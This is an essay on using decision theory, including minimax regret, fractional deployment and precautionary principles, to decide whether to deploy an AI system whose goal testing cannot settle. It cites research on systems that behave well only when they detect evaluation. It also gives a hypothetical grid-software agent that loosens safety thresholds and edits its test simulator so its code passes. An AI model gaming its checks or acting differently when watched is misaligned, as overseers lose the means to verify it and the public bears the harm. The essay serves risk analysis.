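# Irreversibility, quasi-option value and catastrophic hypotheses in AI deployment decisions

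## The decision: deploying an AI system whose goal is only partly known

AI developers test a system before deploying it to users or on real tasks. Tests show what the system does in the situations the testers thought of, but they may not reveal its goal, because two quite different goals can produce the same behavior throughout testing. This is often harmless, but it matters a great deal if one of the goals that fit the test results would lead to an irreparable loss after deployment.

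The developer then faces a problem in decision theory, the study of how to choose when the results of a choice depend on unknown facts. Statisticians and economists have worked on such problems since Abraham Wald's papers of the 1930s and 1940s, and have applied the results to medical treatment and climate policy. Few of them have considered the aims of an AI system, and applying their methods to this problem takes some care.

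### Why behaviour does not settle the goal

A goal hypothesis is a claim about what an AI system is trying to achieve that fits all the behaviour observed so far. There are usually many such hypotheses, and a theorem by Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) shows why. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* examines what an observer could learn about a person's preferences from the person's behaviour. It models the person as a reward function, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns a reward function into a policy, the full rule for how to act. The observer sees the policy and has to infer the reward function and the planner from it. The theorem states that for every policy π and every reward function R there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. This is true because p can be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it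 receives. For example, someone who walks to the bakery every morning may love bread and plan well, or may hate bread and systematically choose actions that go against their preferences.

Nobody believes that people have planners of that sort, but preferring the simplest explanation does not rule them out, and Armstrong and Mindermann spend most of their paper on why. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair. A planner that always returns the policy π, joined to a reward function that is zero everywhere, takes hardly more code than π alone, so it is among the simplest pairs. Every sensible pair (p, R) also has a mirror image (−p, −R), which describes a person who wants the exact opposite and pursues it exactly backwards, and the two minus signs add almost nothing to the program. The argument needs a "reasonable" programming language, a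 term nobody has defined precisely. But it already assumes that the observer knows the policy perfectly, so further observation would not help.

Armstrong and Mindermann were concerned with AI systems that infer human preferences in order to serve them, but their proof does not require the observed agent to be human. It requires a policy, a set of possible reward functions and a free choice of planner, and these terms can describe an AI system as easily as a person. A fair objection is that people know more about an AI system's planner than about a human's. Developers trained the system to score well, and a system that performs brilliantly is unlikely to be acting against its own goal. Accepting this objection rules out the more far-fetched pairs of planner and reward function.

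Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, assumed a system that is competent and does the best it can by its own model of the world. They still found that its behaviour only partly determines what it will do somewhere new. In their example, a medical AI has correctly learned the effects of two treatments on the patients it trained with, and is then given patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure. Two internal models fit the training data exactly. Working through the equations gives treatment 1 an average payoff of 0.8 for the new patients under one model, against 0.2 for treatment 0. Under the other model, treatment 0 has the higher payoff, at 0.8 against 0.4. An observer cannot say which treatment the system will choose, even knowing its goal.

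An AI system's goal can also remain uncertain. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) analyses how much different kinds of data reveal about a reward function, and shows that several reward functions often fit equally well even when the data are infinite. This ambiguity is harmless if all the compatible reward functions lead to the same outcome in use. Doubling every reward, for instance, does not change which behaviour is optimal. A developer therefore need not know the exact goal, provided that none of the reward functions that fit the data would lead to a bad outcome.

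It is harder to rule out the bad candidates by testing when a system can tell that it is being tested. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) models systems whose behaviour may depend on any signal correlated with the evaluation. A system that always behaves well and one that behaves well only when the signal is present produce test results with identical distributions, so no verdict computed from those results can separate them. A pass therefore shows only that the system complies under test. This result assumes that systems are flexible enough to use the signal and that evaluators see only behaviour, so evidence from inside the system might still distinguish between the two.

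### What makes a surviving hypothesis catastrophic

Many wrong goals would be little more than a nuisance, but *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) sets out conditions under which a wrong goal is catastrophic. A consequentialist objective, in the paper's sense, scores outcomes and ignores how the agent reached them. The designer's true preferences are too complicated to write down, so the agent maximises a proxy instead, and does so very effectively if it is very capable.

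Their example is a coding agent that maintains an electricity grid's software. Its proxy counts outages and checks whether the code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds and the count falls. Then it edits the simulator, and the code keeps passing the tests. The grid is now at serious risk of a catastrophic blackout.

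Anyone could patch that particular hole after seeing it. The trouble is how many holes there are, and the paper's main theorem puts a number on this. Fix a safety threshold somewhere between the value of a world with a useless agent in it and the value of a world that a capable agent has optimised for an arbitrary objective. To keep performance above the threshold, the proxy must carry I bits of information about the true preferences, with

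I ≥ D / a.

Here D grows roughly with the number of bits needed to pick out one safe outcome. The divisor a is the best chance, averaged over the environments the agent might face, that a capable agent has of bringing about any single outcome it aims at. If a is tiny, the designer has to specify many safe fallbacks. For the coding agent, Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing a single outcome would take terabytes, and that the designer might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

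Those magnitudes are guesses, and the bound depends heavily on its assumptions. The theorem treats the values of different outcomes as independent, so an agent that learns one outcome is good learns nothing about similar outcomes. A second version lets the agent generalise within clusters of similar outcomes, but the clusters remain independent of one another. Human preferences have far more structure than either version includes. The agent in the model also pursues one fixed objective and has full knowledge of its environment, which may or may not be true of any given trained system.

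Let K, the catastrophic hypothesis, be the goal hypothesis under which deployment causes an unrecoverable loss, and let G be the rival, benign hypothesis. A typical K is that the system is pursuing a fixed, misspecified objective of the kind the theorem covers and will be capable enough, once deployed, to act on it. The theorem then explains why K would be so bad if true. The same model suggests how K could remain plausible after a long run of good results. In the model, simple or random behaviour is safe, and an agent with a poor proxy can do better than a useless one if its capabilities are tightly limited. A record of useful work under tight limits therefore fits K as well as G.

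### Partial identification

A developer left with both G and K faces what econometricians call partial identification. Data and credible assumptions narrow the truth to a set of possibilities, and more data of the same kind would not narrow it further. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, contrasts this with sampling error, which shrinks towards zero as the sample grows.

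A larger sample reduces sampling error but not the uncertainty caused by missing answers. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) reports that the US Current Population Survey had a response rate of 67.1% in July 2025, which is high next to most private surveys. If half of those who respond answer yes to a question, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points with 1,000 respondents and about 0.16 with 100,000. But the third who did not respond might all have said yes, or all no, so the share of yes in the whole population could be anywhere from about 34% to 66%. Approaching more households at the same response rate would not narrow that range. Narrowing it would take either another kind of data, such as administrative records on the people who did not answer, or an assumption about them. Manski's "Law of Decreasing Credibility"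 holds that the stronger the assumptions, the less believable the conclusion.

Dominitz and Manski write about AI as a tool for handling such problems, but deploying an AI system poses a closely parallel problem. The system's behaviour under test corresponds to the households that answered the survey, and its behaviour after deployment, with real access and nobody checking, corresponds to the third that did not. Running another million test conversations only adds more respondents. Assuming that the system will act in use as it did in testing is like assuming that the households that did not answer resemble those that did, which may be true but which the survey did not establish.

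### The running example and three decision rules

The following example uses invented numbers. If the developer does not deploy, the payoff is 0. If it deploys fully, it gains B = 100 when G is true and loses C = 1,000 when K is true. The probability of K is p, and the fraction of full deployment that the developer chooses is δ. For now, the developer can choose only δ = 0 (no deployment) or δ = 1 (full deployment).

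| Payoff | G is true | K is true |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy fully | +100 | −1,000 |
| Do not deploy | 0 | 0 |

Zero is the value the world would have if nobody deployed the agent, a baseline of the kind that *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) recommends. A robot that knocks over a vase leaves the world below that baseline, but this is hardly a catastrophe. The paper calls a fall catastrophic only if it goes a good part of the way towards a world unrelated to human preferences, where the benefits of human activity are gone. C stands for a fall of that kind. The loss would surely be more than ten times the gain from one AI product, but the smaller figure makes the arithmetic easier to follow.

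Neither action is better in both columns, so the developer needs a rule. The oldest is expected value, which weights each payoff by its probability and picks the action with the highest total. Not deploying is worth 0. Full deployment is worth (1 − p)B − pC, which is positive when

p < B / (B + C) = 100 / 1,100 ≈ 9.1%.

At p = 5%, full deployment is worth 95 − 50 = 45, and at p = 20%, it is worth 80 − 200 = −120. Raising the loss C from 1,000 to 10,000 lowers the threshold to about 1%.

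The rule needs a value for p, which is hard to get when the test results underdetermine the system's goal. Suppose the results have the same probability, L, under G and K. By Bayes' rule, the probability of K after the tests is pL / (pL + (1 − p)L), which equals p. The tests may have ruled out many other hypotheses, but they haven't changed the relative probability of G and K, so the developer has to base p on theory, experience with other systems, or a hunch.

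Wald studied maximin, a rule that doesn't use p and picks the action whose worst possible outcome is best. The worst outcome of full deployment is −1,000 and the worst outcome of not deploying is 0, so maximin picks not deploying. It would do so for any C above zero and any B, because it ignores gains. The statistician L. J. Savage objected to this pessimism in a 1951 review of Wald's book and proposed using regret instead. Regret is how far an action's outcome falls short of the best outcome available had the truth been known. Minimax regret picks the action whose largest possible regret is smallest.

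| Regret | G is true | K is true | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy fully | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Do not deploy | 100 | 0 | 100 |

With these numbers, minimax regret also rules out deployment, but for a different reason, and the agreement depends on the stakes. If success brought 1,000 and failure lost 100, maximin would still rule out deployment, but minimax regret would favor it, since the largest regret from deploying would be 100 and the largest from holding back would be 1,000. Manski notes that people sometimes confuse the two rules, though they lead to the same choice only in special cases. They also differ when the developer may choose a δ between 0 and 1.

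### Irreversible actions and irreversible consequences

An action is irreversible if nobody can take it back, and a consequence is irreversible if nobody can undo it. With AI systems, often only one of the two is irreversible. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can quickly withdraw it. If the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy, it cannot, because other people now have them. Withdrawing a model also does not undo harm already done. In the grid example, the utility could remove the coding agent and restore the old thresholds within the hour, but it could not bring back people who had already died in the blackout.

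The loss C is an irreversible consequence in this sense. K causes a loss of 1,000 even if the developer shuts the system down as soon as the harm appears, so withdrawing the system reduces the loss only if it happens before the harm. The decision not to deploy is easy to reverse, since the developer can deploy next year, but its consequences may still be permanent for some people, such as a patient whom the system would have saved in the meantime.

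There are serious arguments for four answers to the developer's problem. The developer could hedge by deploying to a fraction of users or tasks, which minimax regret can recommend when partial deployment is an option. It could refrain from deploying, based on maximin or a precautionary principle, meaning any rule that calls for protective action against a serious threat before the threat is scientifically established. It could wait and learn, to gain what economists call quasi-option value, the value of information it can still use because it postponed an irreversible choice. Or it could deploy fully, on the grounds that the expected benefits outweigh the risk.

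## The case for deploying a fraction as a hedge

The economist Charles Manski has long argued that a planner who cannot tell which of two treatments is better can give one to part of a population and the other to the rest. By "treatment" he means anything a planner can assign to people, such as a drug, a school programme or a prison sentence. His examples come mostly from medicine, education and climate policy, so applying the argument to the release of an AI system extends his work.

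*Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness* (Manski 2009) starts from how investors diversify. An investor can put a dollar into stocks when bonds turn out to do better, or into bonds when stocks do better. Putting everything into stocks rules out the second mistake but risks making the first with every dollar. A mixed portfolio is certain to misplace some of the money, but it limits how much. An AI developer can likewise err by deploying when K is true or by holding back when G is true. Manski prefers to weigh each error by the resulting loss of welfare. He sees no intrinsic reason to treat the two as differently as common practice does, which puts the burden of proof on the innovation and keeps the status quo until the evidence against it is strong.

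### The x-pox example

Suppose a new disease, x-pox, infects everyone in a community and kills everyone who goes untreated. Researchers have two treatments and know that exactly one works, but not which one. Taking both is fatal, and there is no time for an experiment. If the health agency gives everyone the same treatment, everyone will live or everyone will die. If it gives each treatment to half the people, half are certain to survive. Manski thinks one can reasonably argue for either policy. The community can hedge in this way, but an individual patient cannot, because each patient can take only one treatment.

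*Fractional Treatment Rules for Social Diversification of Indivisible Private Risks* (Manski, 2005) gives an earlier version in which x-pox threatens all of humanity and the planner has probabilities. Treatment a is the right one with probability 0.3 and treatment b with probability 0.7. A planner who maximises the expected number of survivors gives everyone treatment b, and so accepts a 30% chance of human extinction. A planner who maximises the expected logarithm of the survival rate gives treatment b to 70% of people and treatment a to the other 30%. The logarithm falls without limit as the survival rate approaches zero, so this planner will not risk losing everyone. Manski writes that in the planner's place he would probably want a function of this kind, perhaps an even more cautious one.

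The running example shows that uncertainty alone does not justify a hedge. Deploying to a fraction δ has an expected value of δ[(1 − p)B − pC], which is linear in δ, so full deployment is best if the bracket is positive and no deployment is best if it is negative. Under maximin, the best choice is also an extreme, δ = 0.

A developer for whom a loss twice as large is more than twice as bad may still hedge. Suppose the world without the system is worth 1,000, so full deployment under K destroys everything, and the developer maximises the expected logarithm of the world's value. Manski's formula for this case gives δ = 45% when p is 5%. But he proves that such a planner does not use an innovation whose expected outcome is no better than the status quo, so δ is zero once p reaches 9.1%. Applying these results requires a value for p, which the test results do not supply.

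### Deriving the minimax-regret fraction

Minimax regret gives a reason to hedge that does not depend on p. Suppose the developer can choose any fraction δ of full deployment, from 0 to 1, and that this brings the same fraction of the gain or loss. If G is true, the best choice was full deployment, worth B, but the developer got only δB, so its regret is B(1 − δ). If K is true, the best choice was not to deploy, worth 0, but the developer lost δC, so its regret is δC.

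| Fraction deployed (δ) | Regret if G is true | Regret if K is true | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 5% | 95 | 50 | 95 |
| 9.1% | 90.9 | 90.9 | 90.9 |
| 20% | 80 | 200 | 200 |
| 100% | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

As δ rises, regret under G falls steadily to zero and regret under K climbs from zero. The larger of the two is smallest where they are equal:

B(1 − δ) = Cδ, so δ* = B / (B + C) = 100 / 1,100 ≈ 9.1%.

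This is a special case of Manski's formula for choosing between a familiar treatment and a new one. If the familiar treatment is known to yield W, and the new one yields between L and U, the share of people who should get the new one is (U − W) / (U − L). Here W is 0, U is 100 and L is −1,000.

When either of two treatments might be the better one, the minimax-regret choice is always to split between them. As one treatment's share grows, the regret if it is the worse one rises from zero and the regret if it is the better one falls to zero, so the two are equal at some share in between. Manski shows that this holds for any continuous welfare function that increases with the average outcome, though the size of the share changes. With logarithmic welfare and a starting value of 1,000, it falls from 9.1% to 8.3%.

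With these numbers, the hedge only lowers the largest regret from 100, for not deploying, to 90.9. To get that reduction, the developer accepts a loss of 90.9 if K is true and a gain of only 9.1 if G is true. Hedging helps most when B and C are equal. If both were 100, δ* would be 50% and the largest regret would drop by half. If B were 100 and C were 10,000, δ* would be about 1% and the largest regret about 99.

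### Why the fraction equals the break-even probability

The figure of 9.1% is also the probability of K at which full deployment breaks even in expected value. Breaking even requires (1 − p)B = pC, where p is the probability of K, and equal regret requires (1 − δ)B = δC, where δ is the fraction deployed. Both equations balance a forgone gain of B against a loss of C, so p and δ have the same solution.

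Another way to see the connection is to imagine an opponent who sets p to maximize the developer's expected regret, knowing that the developer will respond as well as it can. If p is below 9.1%, the developer deploys fully and its expected regret is pC. If p is above 9.1%, it holds back and its expected regret is (1 − p)B. Both amounts are less than 90.9, so the opponent chooses 9.1%, where expected regret is 90.9 whatever the developer does.

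The two quantities still mean different things. A developer who put the probability of K at 1% and maximised expected value would deploy to everyone, while one who minimised maximum regret would still deploy to 9.1%. Manski counts it as a political advantage that people who disagree about probabilities can accept the same minimax-regret allocation, provided they agree on what is possible. For an AI system, colleagues with very different estimates of p would have to agree only on B and C, though even that may be difficult.

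Deploying to 9.1% of users differs from taking a 9.1% chance of deploying to everyone. Manski (2022), in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory*, points out that a planner restricted to all-or-nothing choices can also lower the maximum expected regret by choosing at random. In the running example, this lottery has an expected regret of 90.9 under either hypothesis, as does deploying to the fraction. But if K is true, deploying to the fraction loses 90.9 for certain, while the lottery has a one in eleven chance of losing 1,000 and otherwise loses nothing. Likewise, choosing everyone's x-pox treatment by a coin toss would give each person an even chance of living, but with an even chance that everyone dies.

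The case for a fraction also depends on partial identification. *Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret* (2022) notes that Manski's rules are fractional even when the planner knows exactly which possibilities the data leave open. Manski also considers a planner who has run only a small trial of a new treatment and would learn its success rate from a large enough one. If welfare is linear, every sensible rule then gives the treatment to nobody if the trial produced fewer successes than some cut-off, and to everybody if it produced more. Only a result exactly at the cut-off can justify a split. A developer that hasn't run enough tests is in that position and should probably run more, whereas the argument for a standing hedge applies when more tests would not help.

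### How an irrelevant option can change the answer

In 1954 the statistician Herman Chernoff pointed out that under minimax regret, adding an option that the rule rejects can change which of the other options it selects. He considered this a very serious objection to the rule.

Suppose that the developer in the running example could also publish the system's weights, an all-or-nothing step that would gain 1,000 if G is true and lose 5,000 if K is true. The maximum regret from publishing is 5,000, so a developer using minimax regret would not publish. But the best outcome available under G is now 1,000 instead of 100, and the regret under G from ordinary deployment to a fraction δ is 1,000 − 100δ. Setting this equal to the regret under K, 1,000δ, gives δ = 90.9%. Adding the option to publish makes the recommended deployment ten times as large, even though the developer would not take that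 option.

Manski (2019), in *Econometrics for Decision Making*, replies that consistency of this sort is not a virtue in itself. He cites the economist Amartya Sen, who argued that such axioms cannot settle the matter without the context of the decision. For Manski, the inconsistency matters only if it reduces welfare. One option dominates another if it does at least as well in every possible state of the world and better in some. A unique minimax-regret choice is never dominated, and if there are several, at least one is generally undominated.

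This is a good reply to the charge that the rule is irrational, but it doesn't help the developer much. Deploying 90.9% does better under G and deploying 9.1% does better under K, so neither dominates. The recommendation therefore depends on which options the developer lists, and a developer keen to deploy could add an extravagant one. Anyone using the rule should settle the list before calculating and be ready to defend each option.

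### Adaptive diversification

The case for hedging is stronger if decisions come in sequence. Suppose x-pox strikes in two waves. Giving each treatment to half of the first wave amounts to a randomised experiment. Half of those patients die, but the agency learns which treatment works and can save everyone in the second wave.

Manski calls the general rule adaptive minimax regret. In each period the planner calculates the minimax-regret fraction from what it knows at the time and applies it to the new cohort, the people who need treatment in that period. In his example, a school district knows that its pupils complete an average of 2.7 of the four high-school grades within four years. It is considering a summer programme to prepare them, and at first has no idea what the average would be with the programme.

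| Years since the programme began | Possible average with the programme | Share of the new cohort enrolled |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 4 | 32.5% |
| 1 | 0.9 to 3.9 | 40% |
| 2 | 1.7 to 3.7 | 50% |
| 3 | 2.4 to 3.4 | 70% |
| 4 | 3.1 | 100% |

The first share is (4 − 2.7) / (4 − 0), or 32.5%. After a year, the district sees that 90% of the enrolled pupils have completed their first grade, so the average must lie between 0.9 and 3.9, and the share rises to (3.9 − 2.7) / (3.9 − 0.9), or 40%. By the fourth year it knows the programme is better and enrols everyone. No cohort sacrifices anything for later ones, because each gets the allocation that minimises the largest regret given what the district knows. Manski (2008), in *Adaptive partial policy innovation*, adds that the rule maximises what the planner learns over time.

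Conventional trials, by contrast, usually treat only a small fraction of the people who might benefit. A typical trial for US drug approval treats two or three thousand people, and the Perry Preschool Project, a famous education experiment, treated about sixty children. The participants are often volunteers or pupils at particular schools, whereas the adaptive rule draws at random from everyone concerned. Many trials are also too short to observe the outcome that matters, so researchers may measure cholesterol instead of heart attacks.

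The largest difference is in how the planner uses the results. After a conventional trial, a statistical test usually decides whether everyone gets the new treatment or no one does. The test keeps the chance of wrongly adopting the treatment low, but doesn't account for how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Manski's *Adaptive Minimax-Regret Treatment Choice with Application to Drug Approval* suggests that regulators could instead permit partial marketing of a new drug.

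Staged deployment of an AI system could follow the same rule. In the running example, the developer would deploy to 9.1% and recalculate after each stage. With only two hypotheses, the fraction would stay at 9.1% until the evidence ruled one out. It would then go to 100% if K was ruled out, or to zero if G was. The school district was certain to learn something about its pupils' grades every year, but a developer may learn nothing about a system's goal.

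### What counts as a fraction of an AI deployment

Manski's fraction is a randomly chosen share of a population, and the closest equivalent for an AI system is a randomly chosen share of its users. A developer could also deploy the system for only some tasks, but it would probably start with those where mistakes do little harm rather than choose at random. This is sensible, but 9.1% of the tasks may then account for much less than 9.1% of the possible gain and loss, so the formula no longer applies directly. Limiting the number of copies that run at once is a better approach if the harm depends on how much the copies can do together.

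Developers can also restrict permissions. In the grid example, they might let the agent propose changes to the software but not install them. Every user then gets the system, so the population is not split. Manski uses a similar case to show that his result does not extend neatly to three treatments. He adds a third treatment that performs, in every state of the world, exactly as well as the minimax-regret mixture of the first two. Giving everyone the third treatment is then as good as dividing people between the first two.

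A restricted agent that gained 9.1 under G and lost 90.9 under K would be a treatment of this kind. A well-chosen restriction could cut the loss by a larger proportion than the gain. If it kept half the unrestricted system's gain and reduced the loss to 50, regret would be 50 under either hypothesis, compared with 90.9 from deploying the unrestricted system to 9.1% of users. A developer should therefore check whether it can build a safer version for all its users before dividing them.

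Dividing users at random also raises the ethical objection that it treats like people unequally. Manski answers that equal treatment can mean giving people the same chance of each treatment before the draw or giving them the same treatment after it. Random division is equal only in the first sense. Democracies usually insist on the second, as when people with the same income, deductions and exemptions owe the same tax. But they accept the first for jury service, random tax audits and the American green card lottery, and under medical ethics it is enough for randomised trials when doctors do not know which treatment is better.

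Manski does not claim that this settles the question, and he shows how to include the objection in the calculation. In *Social Planning under Uncertainty* (2023), he describes a planner who subtracts a fixed cost from welfare whenever people receive different treatments. The best choice may then be to divide people between treatments or to give everyone the same one. In the running example, hedging lowers the largest regret by only 9.1 compared with not deploying, so not deploying is better if the fixed cost is above 9.1. The fixed cost could represent the ethical objection or the expense of running a partial release.

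### The assumptions behind the result

The 9.1% figure depends on assumptions that Manski states, and some of them are doubtful for AI. Outcomes must be bounded because the formula requires a worst case. It is hard to see how anyone would establish a limit on the harm from an unrecoverable catastrophe. The calculation also treats G and K as the only possibilities. As Manski says, this kind of decision theory does not deal with hypotheses that nobody has thought of.

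Welfare must also be linear in the fraction deployed, so that a tenth of the deployment brings a tenth of the gain or a tenth of the loss. This is plausible enough for the gain, since a product with a tenth of the users may well do about a tenth of the good, but much less plausible for the loss. If a single copy of the grid agent could cause the blackout, deploying a tenth as many copies would not make the blackout a tenth as bad.

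Finally, treatment must be what Manski calls individualistic, meaning that one person's treatment does not affect what happens to anyone else. X-pox meets this condition, because a patient who takes the wrong drug harms only himself. But a failure of the grid agent would also cut off electricity to people who never used it. Manski (2009), in *The 2009 Lawrence R. Klein Lecture*, finds that even when treatments interact, the minimax-regret allocation is still a fraction in a large class of problems. He accepts, though, that interaction can make diversification impossible, and gives carbon emissions as an example. A government could set different rules for different firms, but each firm's emissions would still change the climate of the whole planet.

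## The case for not deploying: maximin and precautionary principles

Deploying to a fraction of users is a poor hedge if a small deployment could do as much damage as a large one. The developer may then prefer not to deploy at all. Maximin recommends not deploying even if a small deployment would do less damage, and regardless of the sizes of the gain and the loss. If full deployment would gain 1,000,000 under G and lose only 1 under K, maximin would still rule out deploying to a single user.

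Maximin favours holding back as long as deployment can do net harm and holding back cannot. If holding back could also end in disaster, the developer would have to compare the two disasters, and maximin might favour deployment.

Maximin has the practical advantage that the developer only has to rank the outcomes from best to worst. Minimax regret also requires their magnitudes, such as whether C is ten times B or ten thousand times B. But an example in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* shows how ignoring magnitudes can lead to a bad choice. One option yields 7 in the first scenario and 6 in the second, and the other yields 15 and 5. Maximin picks the first option, giving up a possible 8 to avoid losing 1. If the first scenario had a probability of 99%, that choice would be absurd. Defenders of maximin as a form of precaution therefore limit it to certain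 situations.

### When maximin is reasonable

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed the best-known set of limits in 2006. He adapted them from John Rawls, the political philosopher, who had asked when people choosing the basic rules of their society could reasonably judge each option by its worst outcome. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports them, Gardiner's conditions for using maximin are that

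- the decision makers cannot know the probabilities of the outcomes, or can know them only very insecurely;
- they care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees;
- the options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes;
- the outcomes under consideration are realistic.

Gardiner's everyday example is buying insurance. He also thinks these conditions explain the argument over climate change, where people disagree more about whether the conditions hold than about what precaution means. The same is probably true of AI.

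The lack of reliable probabilities is the easiest condition to establish, because the test results do not give the developer a value for p. But a developer who has no idea whether p is 1% or 4% may still have good reason to put it below 5%, perhaps because the system has no access to anything it could use to cause a catastrophe. In the running example, that is enough to show that full deployment has a positive expected value, but a developer who followed maximin would ignore this information.

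It is harder to show that people care little about the gains. The guaranteed minimum is the world without the new system. If the system writes code slightly better than its predecessor, most people could do without the improvement. But if it might find treatments for fatal diseases, people with those diseases have good reason to care. Jonathan Aldred interprets the condition to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no gain could make up for them. This version is easier to satisfy, since people can value a cure highly and still refuse to risk extinction for it. The answer also depends on whose preferences count. The developer's are a poor guide, because it collects the revenue from a deployment while most of the harm under K would fall on other people.

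Full deployment has an unacceptable outcome by the definition of K, but a limited release may not. If harm is proportional to the size of the deployment, releasing the system to 1% of users would lose 10 at worst, which people might well tolerate. Gardiner's conditions would then give no reason to apply maximin to that release, although maximin would reject it if applied. However, if a single copy of the grid agent could cause the blackout, every release has the same unacceptable worst case. Gardiner's conditions also require the guaranteed minimum to be acceptable. It usually is when the alternative is to keep using existing software, but not if people face a disaster that only the new system could avert.

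If we set aside whether K is realistic, these conditions support maximin most strongly when a system is very capable, its advantages over existing tools are modest, and even a small release could do the full damage. They support it only weakly when the benefits are large and the developer can confine the harm.

Gardiner also claimed that his principle matches people's intuitions about clear cases of precaution. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes this and argues that a handful of precautionary practices from navigation match those intuitions better, though the practices cannot be ranked from weak to strong. A captain in fog, for example, might slow down, post a lookout or drop anchor. An AI developer can likewise monitor a system, restrict its permissions or withhold it, and withholding it is not always the most careful choice.

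### What the different precautionary principles require

Precautionary principles grew partly out of anger at past regulation. Authorities ignored warnings that asbestos caused lung disease, for example, because nobody had proved it, and the proof came too late for many of the people exposed. The usual summary, "better safe than sorry", covers rules with very different consequences for the developer.

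Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, a 1992 United Nations declaration on the environment, is one of the weaker versions of the precautionary principle. Where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, governments may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against it. The idea carries over easily to AI deployment. A developer could not use the lack of proof for K as a reason to skip safeguards, but it could still deploy to a few closely monitored users, or even to everyone if it had taken the cost-effective measures. It could also argue that the benefits justify the risk.

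The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, a critic of broader versions of the precautionary principle, has proposed two narrower ones. His Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle applies when regulators don't know how likely or how large an irreversible harm would be. They should then accept a loss now to keep the ability to prevent the harm later, much as an investor pays for an option, the right to buy or sell something later at a price fixed now. For an AI developer, the loss is whatever it gives up by holding back. The principle allows a limited release if the developer could still prevent the irreversible harm afterwards, for instance by withdrawing a model that runs only on its own servers. It counts strongly against publishing the model's weights, because the developer would then lose that ability.

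Sunstein's Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle calls for special precautions against catastrophic worst cases, even when regulators cannot say how probable they are. K is the sort of worst case he has in mind. But a special precaution could be a safer design, a small release or a ban, and the choice among them depends on how much each would reduce the danger and what drawbacks it would have.

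About 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists wrote a stronger version of the precautionary principle at the 1998 Wingspread conference. Their statement calls for precautionary measures against threats to health or the environment even if scientists have not fully established cause and effect. It also places the burden of proof on those who propose an activity and requires them to consider alternatives, including doing nothing.

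The burden of proof could decide whether an AI system can be deployed. If the developer must prove that K is false, behavioural tests that cannot distinguish K from G will never be enough. The developer would need some other kind of evidence, perhaps from inside the system, even for a limited release, because that too is an activity that requires proof. If the developer must prove only that a particular release is safe, it could justify a small one by showing that the system would lack the access it needs to do irreparable harm, whatever its goal. The Wingspread statement does not specify which of these the proponent must prove.

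Hopster (2021), in *Climate Uncertainty, Real Possibilities and the Precautionary Principle*, builds a decision rule from elements that recur in statements of the precautionary principle, largely following the philosopher Daniel Steel. The rule calls for a remedy when the threatened damage is serious enough and the evidence for it is good enough. The remedy should be proportionate to the threat, have as few side effects as possible, and must not be worse than the threat. Hopster would use the rule only where the evidence is too poor for ordinary cost-benefit analysis. The rule can support a ban on deployment, but a ban might be disproportionate if a limited release would remove most of the danger.

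In the running example, maximin forbids any release, and so does the Wingspread statement if the developer has to disprove K. The other principles could allow a limited release, provided that it really limits the harm.

### The dispute over coherence

The philosopher Martin Peterson objected on more basic grounds in 2006 that a precautionary principle precise enough to guide decisions will contradict other requirements a reasonable person would accept. Stewart (2024) restates and extends this argument in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*.

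Peterson first criticizes the principle that one should prefer whichever of two actions is less likely to cause a catastrophe, and be indifferent if they are equally likely to cause one. The principle forbids deployment in the running example whenever p is above zero, because not deploying cannot cause K's loss. Peterson showed that it is inconsistent with three assumptions taken together, namely that a decision maker can rank all the options, that a dominance condition holds, and that an action improves when a bad outcome trades places with a better but less likely one.

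| Outcome | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No catastrophe | 95% | 95% |
| A million deaths | 4% | 1% |
| Human extinction | 1% | 4% |

Each system has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, so the principle requires indifference between them. But System 1 is plainly better, since it is less likely to cause the worse catastrophe. Stewart uses such a pair to prove the contradiction without the ranking and dominance assumptions. However, an advocate of precaution can easily answer this argument by dropping the requirement of indifference and using other considerations to break ties, as Stewart acknowledges in a footnote.

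Peterson's second target is a weaker version of the principle, which he thought no advocate could reasonably reject. It applies to actions that could lead to equally bad catastrophes with non-negligible probability, and it rules out the riskier action only if that action is sufficiently more likely to end in catastrophe. This conflicts with what Peterson calls an Archimedean condition, which requires trade-offs between ordinary benefits and catastrophic risk. If an excellent outcome becomes more likely at the expense of a merely good one, the condition implies that some non-negligible increase in the chance of catastrophe would exactly cancel the advantage.

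Imagine that the developer in the running example has two versions of its system.

| Outcome | Modest version | Ambitious version |
|---|---|---|
| Gain of 100 | 50% | 97% |
| No gain or loss | 49% | 1% |
| Loss of 1,000 | 1% | 2% |
| Expected value | 40 | 77 |

If a 1% chance is not negligible and 2% is enough of an increase over 1%, the principle rules out the ambitious version. However, a developer willing to accept some risk for a much better chance of success may find that version acceptable.

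Thomas Boyer-Kassem replied in 2017 that Peterson's assumptions exclude the cases for which people want a precautionary principle. The Archimedean condition assumes that fatal outcomes can be weighed against non-fatal ones, and Boyer-Kassem argues that anyone who accepts Peterson's version of the principle already rejects this assumption. The condition also treats all outcomes as comparable in value, but some may be incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. Steel had raised a related objection in 2015, arguing that any exact figure for the increase in the chance of catastrophe that would offset a given benefit is arbitrary.

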